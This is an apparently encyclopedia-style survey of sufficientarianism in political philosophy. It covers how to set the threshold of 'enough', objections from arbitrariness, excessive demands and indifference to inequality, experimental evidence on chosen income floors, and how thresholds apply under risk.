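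Axelsen and Nielsen defend freedom from duress as the standard for "enough" by imagining two societies with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has good opportunities in all the central areas of life. In Squandaria, some people lack health care and others have never learned to think critically, but superb facilities for counting blades of grass exactly make up for the lost welfare. A theory based only on contentment would rate the two societies equally, whereas Succeedia does better by the standard of freedom from duress. Davies raises a difficult case for this account, in which a highly dependent person faces no pressure or obstacle but still lives badly for lack of support. Axelsen and Nielsen could count the lack of support as a form of pressure, but "pressure" would then cover almost any unmet need.

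### People who adapt to deprivation

People who live with hardship for a long time often get used to it, and may say they are content with lives that others would refuse. If contentment is the threshold, they seem to have enough. The philosopher Robert Huseby therefore requires people to be content for good reasons, which excludes contentment that results from manipulation. But this requirement doesn't obviously exclude the contentment of a woman who sees her situation clearly and has stopped hoping for more.

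Davies still thinks that how a life feels to the person living it matters to justice, partly because feelings are the best guide to the interests of people who can't form plans. Davies adds a second standard, lower than contentment, which is whether a person finds her life tolerable. Even when she carries on with her life, it can be intolerable in this sense if her burdens wear her down or make her give up things she used to value. Officials can look for evidence beyond what people say. For example, someone who accepts the drowsiness from strong painkillers is probably in serious pain.

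Davies thinks people have a stronger claim to help if they find their lives intolerable, but those who find their lives tolerable can still have a claim. If two tenants live in equally damp flats and only one can't bear it, that tenant has the stronger claim. The other can still demand repairs for the sake of her health, because Davies treats feelings and capacities such as autonomy as separate parts of having enough. Adapting to one's circumstances isn't always suspect, either. People who become disabled often find new goals through careful reflection, and it would be worrying if nobody ever did.

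People with expensive tastes pose the opposite problem. Someone might find life unbearable unless the heating is at 30°C or he flies abroad on holiday several times a year. Davies replies that satisfying him may use up resources that would make several other lives tolerable. Davies also gives priority to people who can't easily change what they find intolerable, and would let officials ask for stronger evidence from someone who seems to have everything he needs.

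Davies accepts that these replies reduce the problem without removing it. The privileged are used to more, so giving any weight to feelings will tend to favour them. If the repair budget covers only one flat, the tenant who has learned to live with damp will wait longer because it bothers her less.

### The arbitrariness objection

Critics say that no level of income or well-being is special enough to justify treating people just below it very differently from people just above it. If the threshold is an income of $10,000 a year, a sufficientarian may give someone earning $9,990 a powerful claim to help and someone earning $10,010 a weak claim or none, even though their lives are nearly identical.

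In some cases the threshold has a natural place. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, gives the example of being well nourished. Once a person has enough food for that, more food does not improve her nutrition, so this reason for helping her no longer applies. Shields calls such reasons satiable, and one of his examples is having enough money for a bus ticket. *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* (2017) points out an ambiguity in this idea. Either more of the good stops being valuable, as extra money does for paying a fare you can already afford, or more is still valuable and we treat some amount as sufficient for another reason. Autonomy looks more like the second kind, so we still need to know what that other reason is.

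Timmer also replies that a threshold can be useful even if nobody knows exactly where it is. After the tsunami of 26 December 2004, many people in Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand lacked food and shelter by any reasonable standard, and relief workers could see this without a precise definition of poverty. When it is unclear whether people are below the threshold, a government could treat them all as below it, put the burden of proof on anyone who says they are above it, or leave the decision to officials.

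That is a good answer for sufficientarians who give somewhat more weight to people below the threshold, but a poor one for those who accept lexical priority. For them, whether someone in the grey zone has enough decides whether her small gain comes before large gains to a million others. We should give a threshold less influence over such decisions the vaguer it is.

Governments also draw precise lines for practical reasons. A country may set the voting age at 18, although people mature gradually, because registrars need a rule they can apply. A poverty line can work the same way. Timmer calls a threshold instrumental when its value comes from some other aim, and mentions one set at the point where further help no longer reduces crime. Such a line isn't arbitrary, and officials can move it when the evidence changes. But a utilitarian could draw the same line for the same reason, so its usefulness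 is no evidence that justice itself contains a threshold.

### Segall's groundlessness argument

Segall argues that even if everyone agreed on where to set the threshold, no value could explain why that threshold matters. The argument applies to sufficientarianism as a view about which outcomes are better, and leaves aside views about what people owe one another. Segall rules out the candidate values one by one, using a threshold of 20 units of well-being.

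Segall first asks for whom it is better when someone below the threshold gets a benefit. Suppose a spoonful of caviar would give a hungry homeless person and a rich connoisseur the same amount of well-being. Sufficientarians would give it to the homeless person, but the recipient's gain can't be the reason, because the connoisseur would gain just as much. The giver's virtue can't be the reason either, because sufficientarians also think it good when a poor man strikes gold without help. The reason also can't be the good of other people or of the group, because sufficientarians prefer levels of 21 and 22 to levels of 19 and 25, although the better-off person has less and the total is lower.

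The theory can even conflict with the interests of the only person affected. Bob's doctors know that he is equally likely to be at 19 or 21, and they must choose his treatment without knowing which. Treatment X would raise him from 19 to 21 but do nothing if he is already at 21. Treatment Y would raise him from 21 to 30 but do nothing if he is at 19. X therefore leaves him at 21 for certain, while Y gives him an even chance of 19 or 30, an average of 24.5. Unless Bob is very averse to risk, Y is better for him, but a sufficientarian who gives lexical priority to benefits below the threshold has to choose X.

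Segall concludes that sufficientarians need an impersonal value, one that can make an outcome better without making it better for anyone. Egalitarians have equality, and prioritarians have the greater importance of helping people who are worse off. Segall considers five candidates for sufficientarians and rejects them all:

- Virtue: there is nothing especially virtuous about choosing X for Bob.
- Desert: sufficientarians usually ignore it, and some are hostile to it.
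- Autonomy: it is unclear why it should matter apart from being good for somebody.
- Priority to the worse off: this supports prioritarianism and gives no special role to a threshold.
- Fairness: someone would have to explain why its demands weaken at the threshold, and to answer that people below it are deprived only restates the view.

Segall's argument depends heavily on measuring everything in units of well-being and comparing gains of equal size. Davies holds that we value control over our own lives for its own sake, and that moving from just too little autonomy to just enough can make an enormous difference. A sufficientarian could say that the threshold marks this difference. But utilitarians and prioritarians will also count so large a benefit, as they do with the hundredth pill in Knight's example. Segall accepts that the argument doesn't apply to theories concerned only with capabilities,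 but adds that such theories can't judge how good an outcome is overall.

The more direct reply is that having enough is itself a basic value. Segall lets prioritarians treat the extra importance of helping the worse off as basic, and doesn't claim that the list of candidates is complete, so sufficientarians can fairly claim the same status for having enough. But Timmer shows that if reaching the threshold is valuable in itself, there is always some reason to get one more person across it. Sufficientarians must then accept the headcount rule as one consideration, though not necessarily the most important. There would be some reason to lift Tom from 9 to 10 even if helping Mara is better overall. That implication seems tolerable, but anyone who sees nothing good in Tom's last unit beyond the unit itself has no reason to accept a basic threshold.

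### Several thresholds instead of one

Davies observes that sufficientarians use a threshold both to identify urgent claims and to mark where claims weaken or end. Using one threshold for both purposes may be part of the difficulty in setting it. Contentment could mark where people's claims end, but it can't determine which claims are urgent, because then everyone who was less than content would have an urgent claim.

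Huseby proposes two thresholds. The upper one is contentment, and the lower one was subsistence in his 2010 account and basic needs in a later version. Benbaji also proposes several, one of which is having "person-making capacities" such as rationality. Davies would include tolerability in the lower threshold. On any of these views, a person who can feed herself but has little else is not destitute, but others should still be concerned about her.

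Thresholds can also apply to different goods, as on Nussbaum's list, so that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. *Defending Sufficientarianism* (2017) combines both ideas by dividing the central areas in Axelsen and Nielsen's account into basic needs and social interests. Each has its own threshold, so that one can take some priority over the other. The aim is to avoid "threshold fetishism", the mistake of pushing people over a line while neglecting those far below it.

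Each extra threshold needs its own argument that it isn't arbitrary, and thresholds can conflict. Suppose the lower threshold is 5 and the upper is 10. One policy lifts two people from 4 to 6, and another lifts three people from 9 to 10. Choosing between them requires deciding how many people must cross the upper threshold to matter as much as one person crossing the lower. The choice is harder when the thresholds measure different goods, and Davies admits to having no good answer when a government must choose between protecting people's autonomy and making their lives tolerable.

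### Should "enough" rise as a society grows richer?

A threshold can be absolute or relative, depending on whether it changes with how much other people have. Timmer's example of an absolute threshold is the number of calories a person needs to stay alive. The European Union uses a relative threshold when it counts people as at risk of poverty if their household income, adjusted for household size, is below 60 per cent of their country's median.

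If every income in a country doubled, a threshold set relative to middle incomes would double too, and just as many people would be below it, although the poorest could now buy twice as much. If a recession cut middle incomes and left the poorest untouched, the threshold would fall, and some of the poorest would end up above it without gaining anything. A purely relative threshold brings back a form of levelling down, a problem for egalitarianism that sufficientarians had hoped to avoid.

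A fixed income threshold has the opposite fault. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that the ancient Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a labourer in the Europe of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The need to go out without shame had not changed, but meeting it had become more expensive. Sen later concluded that a threshold can be absolute in capabilities and relative in income. Axelsen and Nielsen similarly argue that having less than others can leave a person with too little freedom in absolute terms. They add that in some areas of life, nobody has enough unless shares are nearly equal. Political influence is a plausible example, because one citizen's influence shrinks as another's grows.

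The income that counts as "enough" should rise with the cost of what an adequate life requires, including any new technology that people can no longer manage without. The price of taking part in ordinary life often rises with national income, although the calories a person needs do not. A rise is harder to justify when only people's expectations have changed. If a rich country's residents come to find a small car humiliating, they may have too little by a contentment test, whereas the result of a capability test depends on whether they can still get to work and see their friends.

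### What floor do people choose?

In *Choosing Justice*, the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) thought philosophers had failed to agree about justice because they reasoned alone, each from a single point of view. They proposed to put ordinary people in an impartial position and see what they chose. This adapts Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what their place in society will be.

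They drew on 98 experiments with five-person groups of students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The participants studied four principles:

- maximise the lowest income, which is Rawls's difference principle applied to income;
- maximise the average income;
- maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor, which the group must specify;
- maximise the average while keeping the gap between richest and poorest within a set limit.

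In the standard version, each student passed a test on the principles and then made four practice choices. After each choice, the student drew an income class at random and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and could propose others. If all five agreed in a secret ballot, their principle determined which income distributions the experimenters could use to pay them, and each member again drew a place at random. If they didn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution without regard to any principle. In some sessions the students instead earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes, but they didn't know what the task would be when they learned about the principles.

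Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about 78 per cent chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum income, or floor. Ten groups maximised the average alone, and one maximised the lowest income. In 83 of the experiments, groups had to agree unanimously. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the organisers had called for a vote after five minutes. Students said they wanted everyone to have "the basic things", but worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work.

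The groups agreed much less about the level. Leaving out two Maryland groups that defined the floor by a formula, the results in dollars of annual household income were:

| Location | Groups | Mean floor | Median floor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | 11,272 | 10,500 | 2,608 |
| Manitoba | 13 | 10,269 | 10,500 | 2,962 |
| Maryland | 29 | 10,983 | 11,850 | 3,901 |
| Poland | 9 | 19,733 | 21,600 | 4,413 |

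Individual floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. Members' general attitudes to redistribution explained 44 per cent of the variation, and adding location raised this to 57 per cent. By contrast, the students' backgrounds did not predict which principle a group chose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that impartial reasoning produced the principle, which gives it a claim to ethical validity, but that bargaining produced the level.

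Later researchers found more support for Rawls when they changed the task. In *Doing Rawls Justice*, Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate nine income distributions for an imaginary society they did not belong to, so nobody had anything to gain. Most participants weighed several principles, including equality, need and merit, and a considerable minority gave priority to the lowest income, as Rawls recommends. A 1993 experiment by Mitchell and others also seemed to favour Rawls, but Michelbach and colleagues doubt that its measure of inequality could distinguish his followers from egalitarians.

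Wording and framing also matter. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, found that several of the biases that distort decisions about risk also affect choices about fair distribution. In *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, Telle and Tjøtta (2023) kept the options the same and changed only the context of the choice not to redistribute, and the decisions of impartial spectators shifted strongly. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no significant difference in the floors when they varied their own set-up, for instance by removing every mention of justice, but they compared only three to seven groups on each side, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

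The experiments are good evidence that people from fairly different societies can agree to guarantee a minimum and accept inequality above it, but weak evidence that a threshold matters in itself. Someone who may draw the lowest income has a selfish reason to want a floor, just as a homeowner does to buy fire insurance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take this comparison from the philosopher R. M. Hare. Prioritarians might also vote for a floor, since none of the four principles gave people gradually more weight the worse off they were.

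Frohlich and Oppenheimer expect a fair floor to depend on a country's circumstances, and to be lower in China than in the United States. A government could use a similar procedure to find a minimum that its citizens would accept. It would still have to check the figure against the price of food, housing and medicine, because one group unanimously chose $2,000 and another $24,000.

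## Does putting the minimum first demand too much or overlook too much?

After choosing a minimum, a government has to decide how much to give up to secure it. Under lexical priority, it must give up any benefit to people above the line if the same resources could bring someone below it closer to having enough. Some critics think this demands far too much. Others think sufficientarians overlook too much, because the negative thesis makes them indifferent to inequality among people who have enough. The same view can face both objections, and some replies to one strengthen the other.

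### When the last person costs a thousand times more

Suppose 1,000 people in a small country fall below its minimum standard of health. The government has already paid for everything else people need to have enough, and has $400 million left. The cheapest treatment anyone needs costs $1,000, the next costs $2,000, the next $3,000, and so on up to the thousandth, which is for a rare disease and costs $1 million. Treating everyone would cost $500.5 million, but treating the 500 people with the cheapest treatments would cost only about a quarter of that.

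Under lexical priority, the government helps people in order up the list. After helping 893 people, it has $829,000 left. That is not quite enough for the next person, so it spends the money bringing someone closer to the minimum. Nothing is left for parks, concert halls or tax cuts, and 107 people are still below the minimum.

Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that real societies are probably in this position. The argument assumes that a society can give every healthy person a sufficient income. It also assumes that a society can't bring everyone up to sufficient health and safety, even if it spends all it has, because some diseases, accidents and crimes will remain, but that spending more will always bring a few more people up to the threshold. If these assumptions are true, a society that puts the minimum first must spend all its discretionary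 resources on harder and harder cases, and nobody can consume anything above the threshold.

Widerquist offers no evidence for these assumptions, but the first two are hard to deny for a rich country. The third is weaker, since for some diseases more money achieves nothing, at least for today's patients, but it holds for many ordinary dangers. Lowering the speed limit by one mile per hour delays drivers only slightly and prevents a few deaths and serious injuries. Lexical priority requires this reduction and each further one until the roads are completely safe, cars have disappeared, or the damage to the economy pushes more people below the line than the slower traffic saves. The chocolates in Crisp's example also travel by road, and Widerquist argues that we should close the chocolate industry if pain relief always comes before chocolate.

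This problem comes from lexical priority, although Widerquist presents it as an objection to the negative thesis. A sufficientarian who wants "enough first, then equality" would spend the $400 million the same way and never get to equality.

Widerquist also asks why a sufficientarian would want to escape the conclusion. Someone who thinks that consumption above the line doesn't matter for justice should be willing to sacrifice all of it. A maximum may not sound so bad if the line is as high as Crisp's eighty years of high-quality life, but a higher line also puts more people below it and lengthens the list of patients.

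### Knight's four cases

Knight makes a similar complaint without assuming anything about rare diseases. He sets the threshold at 100 units and compares pairs of outcomes. Lexical priority favours the second outcome in every row.

| What lexical priority overrides | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| Number of beneficiaries | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
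| Responsibility and desert | Hard-working "saints" at 200, idle "sinners" at 99 | Saints at 100, sinners at 200 |
| Distribution above the line | 200, 200 and 99 | 300, 100 and 100 |

In the first row, one person loses 100 units so that another can gain one. Crisp could reply that a single unit is trivial and so has no priority. Knight answers that the smallest non-trivial benefit is only slightly larger than the largest trivial one. It's hard to believe that such a small difference could make one benefit outweigh any gain above the line while the other counts for almost nothing.

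The second row concerns whether many small benefits can ever outweigh a serious harm. Knight imagines an airport that can either refurbish a shabby terminal with no risk of serious injury or build a new one, which would probably leave a handful of construction workers seriously injured. The only benefit of the new building would be shorter queues and nicer surroundings for ten million passengers a year. Knight thinks the airport may build it. Opponents of adding up small benefits imagine a person trapped in a transmitter room, suffering electric shocks that can be stopped only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup final. Most people would interrupt it, however many viewers are watching. Knight suspects that we favour the trapped person partly because we can picture a particular victim, whereas the injured builders are only a statistic. That may be right, but the builders also face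 a risk rather than a certain harm, so the airport case alone doesn't settle the question.

In the third row, the saints deserve 200 units and the sinners 90. Lexical priority gives the saints half of what they deserve and the sinners more than twice what they deserve, because the sinners were one unit short. This case, like those in the other rows, is persuasive largely because the shortfall is so small. If the sinners were at 10 instead of 99, far more people would want to help them, just as most people want hospitals to treat reckless drivers. Knight's cases are good evidence that a slight shortfall doesn't outweigh everything else, but weaker evidence about destitution.

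The fourth row is a problem for sufficientarians who try to deal with inequality by adding a second principle for people above the line. The second outcome is about twice as unequal as the first by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure on which 0 means full equality (0.27 against 0.14). A principle of equality that applies only once everyone has enough can't prevent this, because the government makes its choice before that principle applies.

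### Ways to contain the cost

Sufficientarians could set a lower threshold, but this would help the health budget less than it seems to, because the people who cost most to treat are often the sickest and would be below almost any line. If the lower threshold excluded the 500 cheapest cases, the other 500 would still cost $375.25 million. Leaving health out of the minimum and guaranteeing only an income would save money, but Widerquist objects that illness can leave a person with too little just as poverty can, and that Crisp's own example was about pain relief.

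The government could instead give the minimum a heavy but finite weight. Suppose it decides that bringing one person up to the minimum is worth $300,000 of other spending. It then helps 300 people for $45.15 million, and 700 remain below the minimum. At $800,000, it helps 800 people for $320.4 million and has $79.6 million left for other things. At $894,000 or more, it runs out of money, as it would under lexical priority.

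It is hard to justify an exact weight for units below the line, and a small difference in the weight can change which outcome ranks higher. In the first row of Knight's table, if a unit below the line counts for 101 times as much as a unit above it, the second outcome ranks higher, by 20,200 to 20,199. If it counts for 99 times as much, the first ranks higher, by 19,801 to 19,800. Knight adds that weighted sufficientarians and prioritarians both need a formula for how much extra the worse off count, but weighted sufficientarians also need a threshold and a figure for how much reaching it matters.

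In *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, Timmer (2022) tries to keep some lexical priority by using two thresholds. The lower might mark basic needs, and the upper might mark the point where people have more than enough for a very good life. Benefits below the lower threshold have lexical priority over benefits above the upper one, but only weighted priority over benefits in between. Treating a destitute patient would always come before providing yachts for the very rich, but providing good schools for many ordinary families could sometimes come before treating that patient. The upper threshold becomes a social maximum as long as anyone is below the lower one, though it is set at a level where people already live very well.

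Timmer accepts that a small gain to one person below the lower line would outweigh an extra year of good life for a billion people above the upper one. But he argues that such choices hardly ever arise, and that if the upper line were a fortune of $30 million, only about 295,000 people worldwide would have been above it in 2020.

A more serious problem is that the rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose the schools outweigh the patient's treatment. Timmer also allows a large enough benefit above the upper line to outweigh benefits between the lines, so a large enough gain to the rich could outweigh the schools. But the patient's treatment still takes priority over the gain to the rich. A government that can afford only one of the three then has no best choice, because each option is outweighed by another.

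A cost limit seems more practical. Knight cites a remark by Rawls that a society's other essential spending limits what it can spend on health. Any sufficientarian can accept this if "essential" means things like schools and courts, which other people need in order to have enough. But in the health budget case, the government has already paid for those, so a limit would protect parks and concert halls.

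Capping health spending at half the $400 million would help 631 people and turn away the next, who costs $632,000 to help. A cap therefore implicitly gives health a finite weight, and that weight changes with the number of people who are ill. If twice as many people fell ill at every level of cost, the same cap would exclude anyone who costs more than about $446,000, although nobody's health had become less important. A limit on the cost per person avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many people are ill.

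Knight prefers to treat sufficiency as one principle among several. On this view, a distribution is more just the more it gives people enough, raises the total, helps the worse off and respects responsibility, and none of these aims always takes priority. This accommodates Widerquist's conclusion that we must give some minimal weight even to small benefits to people above the line. It also handles all four of Knight's cases, provided the weights are moderate. But the minimum would no longer always come first, so officials would have to tell the thousandth patient that the money did more good elsewhere, and defend the weights behind that decision.

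### Inequality among people who have enough

*How Thresholds Matter* (Axelsen and Shields, 2025) discusses Casal's hospital case, a clear example of what sufficientarians may overlook. Every patient already has enough medicine, food and comfort. The hospital then receives a huge donation that pays for spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and excellent films, and its administrators arbitrarily give all of these to a few patients. This seems unfair, even though everyone still has enough. Casal adds that sufficientarians can't explain why, after a tsunami, billionaires should give more than people who barely have enough, or why progressive taxes are better than regressive ones when both secure the minimum.

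Sufficientarians can reply that the administrators behaved badly, whatever we think of the result. Knight answers with a case where nobody is left to criticise. One woman has 999 units and another has 1,000, only because someone who is now dead discriminated against the first woman because of her race. If we have one unit to give away, it seems right to give it to the first woman. A sufficientarian who holds the negative thesis has to deny that justice favours her. They would also have to deny that justice favours redistributing an inherited fortune made from owning AI systems, if everyone else has enough.

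Many objections to inequality, however, concern its effects on people. Frankfurt accepted that large inequalities can do harm, for instance to democracy, and denied only that they are bad in themselves. Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*, argues that Frankfurt and his followers too readily attribute these harms to poverty. A sufficientarian can object to any harm that leaves someone below the minimum, even if that person isn't poor, but not to a harm that leaves everyone above it.

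Political power is the easiest case for sufficientarians. Hickey (2023) points out in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* that one vote isn't enough if other people have ten. If rich people can buy influence through campaign spending, lobbying and control of the media, someone with plenty of income can still have too little political power.

Low status can also leave people with too little. *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* includes respectful social relations in its standard, so someone whom others treat as inferior may fall short no matter how comfortable her home is.

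Deveaux's best evidence about health comes from the Whitehall studies of British civil servants. The first began in 1967 and covered more than 18,000 people, all of whom earned well above the poverty line. Men in the lower ranks had three times the rate of heart disease of those at the top. Smoking, obesity and similar factors explained only about a third of the variation in deaths. The researchers blamed stress and a lack of control over work.

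The studies are strong evidence that people can suffer serious harm without being poor, but weaker evidence about income gaps, because they compared job ranks. An employer might reduce the harm by giving clerks more control over their work without changing their pay, although Deveaux thinks it misleading to separate low control from the unequal economies where it is so common. A sufficientarian can count a clerk who develops heart disease in middle age as having too little health. But if low rank made the clerk's health only slightly worse and left it above the line, a sufficientarian who holds the negative thesis would not object.

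Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Deveaux reports that researchers were still disputing the link between inequality and life expectancy in 2017, and concedes that sufficientarians can explain it by the larger number of people below the line in more unequal countries. Deveaux also cites evidence that people in more unequal rich countries trust one another less. A sufficientarian could object to that inequality if distrust weakened support for the services that keep people above the line, but not if it only made comfortable lives a little less pleasant.

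### Does the shift thesis avoid the problem?

Shields rejects the negative thesis, partly because it can't condemn regressive taxes, and replaces it with the shift thesis, on which the "rate of change" of the weight of our reasons to benefit people changes abruptly at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 units and the first unit a person receives has a weight of 10. The weight might fall by 1 with each further unit up to the threshold, and by only 0.1 with each unit after that. An ordinary prioritarian's weights would follow a smooth curve, with no abrupt change at 5. Gains above the threshold still count, so inequality there can still matter.

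Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, argues that this leaves Shields with an awkward choice, and uses one of Shields's own examples to show it. With the threshold at 5, compare these outcomes for six people:

- A: five people have 1,000 and one has 3.
- B: all six have 5.
- C: four people have 5, one has 280 and one has 4.

Shields favours A, then C, then B. If bringing people up to the line had absolute priority, B would have to come first, and Shields would face the same objections as the sufficientarians he criticises. Nielsen replies that if bringing people up to the line has only some priority, having enough becomes one moral consideration among many, and the view is hard to tell apart from a pluralism that also values fairness and responsibility.

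After Knight's cases, giving up absolute priority looks like a strength, so the remaining objection is that the view is no longer distinctive. Shields can answer that most pluralists don't think anything special happens at a threshold. But that answer requires a reason for the corner in the graph at the threshold. Satiable reasons, such as the reason to make sure someone is well nourished, justify the corner for some goods, but it is much harder to defend for income in general.

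Even if the shift thesis is true, it doesn't determine which taxes are fair above the line. Pierre-Étienne Vandamme suggests in *Why not More Equality?* that we treat Shields's view as a partial theory of justice, as we might treat feminism. Such a theory covers one kind of injustice, and a full account needs other principles too. On this reading, Shields avoids indifference, but we still need another principle to explain why regressive taxes are unjust.

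Nielsen prefers to keep the negative thesis and argues that the numbers used in examples make it look implausible. If a score of 5 stands for a secure income, good health, decent housing and good schools, it isn't clear what a score of 1,000 could mean, since nobody can have 200 times as much of all that. This is a reasonable caution about examples that measure well-being in units, including Knight's. It applies less to money and power, because one person can own 200 times as much as another.

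### Adding an upper limit

Some philosophers answer the indifference objection with limitarianism, the view that there is an upper limit to how much of certain goods anyone should have. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the term. Its supporters mainly argue that society could meet urgent needs with money the very rich would hardly miss, and that extreme wealth undermines political equality. Hickey argues that sufficientarians should accept a limit too. They already have to defend one threshold, so in Hickey's view defending a second adds little to their burden.

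An upper limit on income would let sufficientarians condemn some inequalities and ignore others. In Hickey's example, the gap between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 may not matter, but the gap between $15,000 and $1 million does. The $15,000 income is just above the floor, and the $1 million income is above the ceiling. A limit would also help settle who pays for the minimum, which sufficientarians often leave open. Ceilings on emissions apply the same idea to pollution. Critics reply that the income ceiling is redundant, because sufficientarians and egalitarians already have reasons to tax the rich for these purposes.

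Hickey also suggests, more tentatively, that anyone who accepts a floor in a world of limited resources must accept a ceiling. If ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to 2, nobody can have more than 12, because the other nine need 18. But this ceiling is only what remains once everyone else has reached the floor. With 300 units it would rise to 282, so it doesn't depend on how much is too much for one person.

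The limit only partly answers Casal's objection. Someone on $16,000 still has no complaint against someone on $900,000, because both fall between the floor and the ceiling. Hickey keeps the limit compatible with the negative thesis by pointing out that limitarians meant it for a world in which many people lack enough. In Casal's hospital everyone has enough, so unmet needs give no reason to share out the films and meals. The argument from political equality could still apply to a wealthy society without poverty, but it would justify a ceiling only if laws on lobbying and campaign money couldn't protect political equality instead.

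### Demands and bounds

Axelsen and Shields think much of this debate confuses the bounds of justice with its demands. The bounds determine which claims count as claims of justice, and the demands determine how to settle conflicts among those claims. For example, even a very lonely person can't demand that the state find them a best friend. The claim fails because it isn't a matter of justice, not because stronger claims outweigh it.

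Philosophers usually take the negative thesis to be about what justice demands, which makes it a rival to equality and priority. Axelsen and Shields suggest that it works better as a claim about the bounds of justice, on which people who have enough no longer have claims of justice to more. An egalitarian could accept that and still favour equality within those bounds. On this reading, Casal's hospital doesn't directly refute the negative thesis, just as pointing to starving foreigners doesn't refute someone who thinks that duties of justice hold only among fellow citizens. A critic has to attack the reason for drawing the boundary there. Even so, the sense that the administrators acted unjustly is some evidence that the boundary is in the wrong place.

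Axelsen and Shields consider three possible reasons for putting it at a threshold. The first is that goods can run out of value. Once a person has enough vitamin K, more does her no good, so she has no claim to more. This reason fails for health and security, which can nearly always improve. The second is that justice has a limit. For example, it might require only that people can flourish, even if they could be healthier. Axelsen and Shields find this more promising, partly because people could then fully achieve justice in principle. If Widerquist is right about rare diseases, they may never do so in practice.

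The third reason is political. We might choose to use the word "justice" so that it excludes the complaints of the very rich and remains useful for criticising deprivation. Axelsen and Shields admit that this reason can't stand alone, since we first need to know why some disadvantages matter more than others.

The bounds reading makes the objection about excessive demands harder to answer. If people above the line have no claim of justice to keep what they have while others lack enough, then people who would enjoy the parks and concert halls have no claim that competes with the thousandth patient's. As far as justice goes, the whole $400 million should be spent on health. A government could justify spending some of it on parks only by arguing that other values can sometimes outweigh justice.

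## How does a minimum apply to risks and to people not yet born?

In the health budget case, the government knew what each treatment would achieve and who would receive it. A flood wall or a limit on emissions instead changes how likely people are to end up with too little, and many of those people do not exist yet.

### Enough before or after the flood

A woman who lives beside a river has a well-being of 12, and the threshold is 10. A flood would leave her with 2. Her town could build a wall that removes the danger, but the levy to pay for it would leave her with 9 for certain.

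We can ask whether she has enough either before or after anyone knows if the river will flood. Beforehand, the natural measure is her expected well-being, which is the sum of each possible level multiplied by its probability. If the flood risk is 10 per cent, her expected well-being without the levy is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11, which is above the line. Afterwards she will have either 12 or 2, and the natural measure is her expected shortfall, which is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The levy would leave her 1 unit short for certain, so it is worse for her on both measures.

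At a risk of 15 per cent, the two measures give different results. Her expected shortfall without the levy rises to 1.2, so the levy now looks better by that measure. But her expected well-being without it is 10.5, still above the line. Under other rules, the better option changes at other levels of risk.

| Rule | Flood risk at which it favours the levy |
|---|---|
| Expected number of people with enough | Never |
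| Shortfall in expected well-being | Above 30% |
| Expected shortfall | Above 12.5% |
| Expected square of the shortfall | Above about 1.6% |
| Worst possible outcome | Any risk at all |

The headcount rule rejects the levy even if a flood is 99 per cent likely, because a 1 per cent chance of having enough is better than none. The rule based only on the worst outcome supports the levy even if the risk is one in a million, because 9 is better than 2. Neither result seems sensible. Squaring the shortfall gives extra weight to being far below the line, so that rule supports the levy even at a relatively low flood risk.

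Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) develop rules that judge shortfalls after the event in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*. They point out that if we look only at expected well-being, it doesn't matter how far someone might fall below the line, as long as the fall is unlikely enough. For example, a woman whose expected well-being was 10.5 before a flood may be left with 2 after it, and her earlier prospects don't help her then.

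There is still some case for judging beforehand. At a risk of 15 per cent, the levy lowers the woman's expected well-being from 10.5 to 9, and nobody else in this example gains from it. She could reasonably refuse to pay, just as Bob in Segall's example could object to the treatment he would get under strict priority.

Good prospects also matter more when people can share their losses. If many neighbours faced independent risks of 15 per cent and could pool their well-being, each could give up 1.5 units and be sure of 10.5. Insurance achieves this only in part, since money can rebuild a house but can't restore someone's health. Judging people by their prospects is therefore most defensible when victims will receive compensation that makes up for their losses.

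### Very small risks

Suppose the levy is cheaper and leaves the woman with exactly 10, so that her expected shortfall with it is zero. Under lexical priority, she must pay it however small the flood risk. If that risk is one in a million, she gives up almost 2 units of expected well-being to avoid an expected shortfall of 0.000008.

Adler and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. They consider a modest principle: if everyone faces the same risk, and everyone's expected well-being is higher under one policy than another, the first policy is better. Suppose the whole town is in the woman's position and the flood risk is 10 per cent. There are three options to compare:

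- no levy, which leaves everyone with 12, or with 2 if there is a flood;
- the cheaper levy, which leaves everyone with 10 for certain;
- a capped option, which leaves everyone with 10, or with 2 if there is a flood.

The levy is better than the capped option because expected well-being is 10 with the levy and 9.2 with the capped option. The capped option differs from having no levy only in what happens above the line, so lexical priority implies that the levy is also better than no levy. But the modest principle implies the opposite, because expected well-being is 11 without the levy and 10 with it.

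Prioritarians violate the modest principle too, though less severely. A prioritarian who values well-being by its square root would treat the 10 per cent flood risk as equivalent to having about 10.62 units for certain, and so would accept a levy of up to 1.38 units for a wall worth only 1 unit in expected well-being. As the risk shrinks, the levy this prioritarian would accept approaches zero, while lexical priority would still require a levy of up to 2 units.

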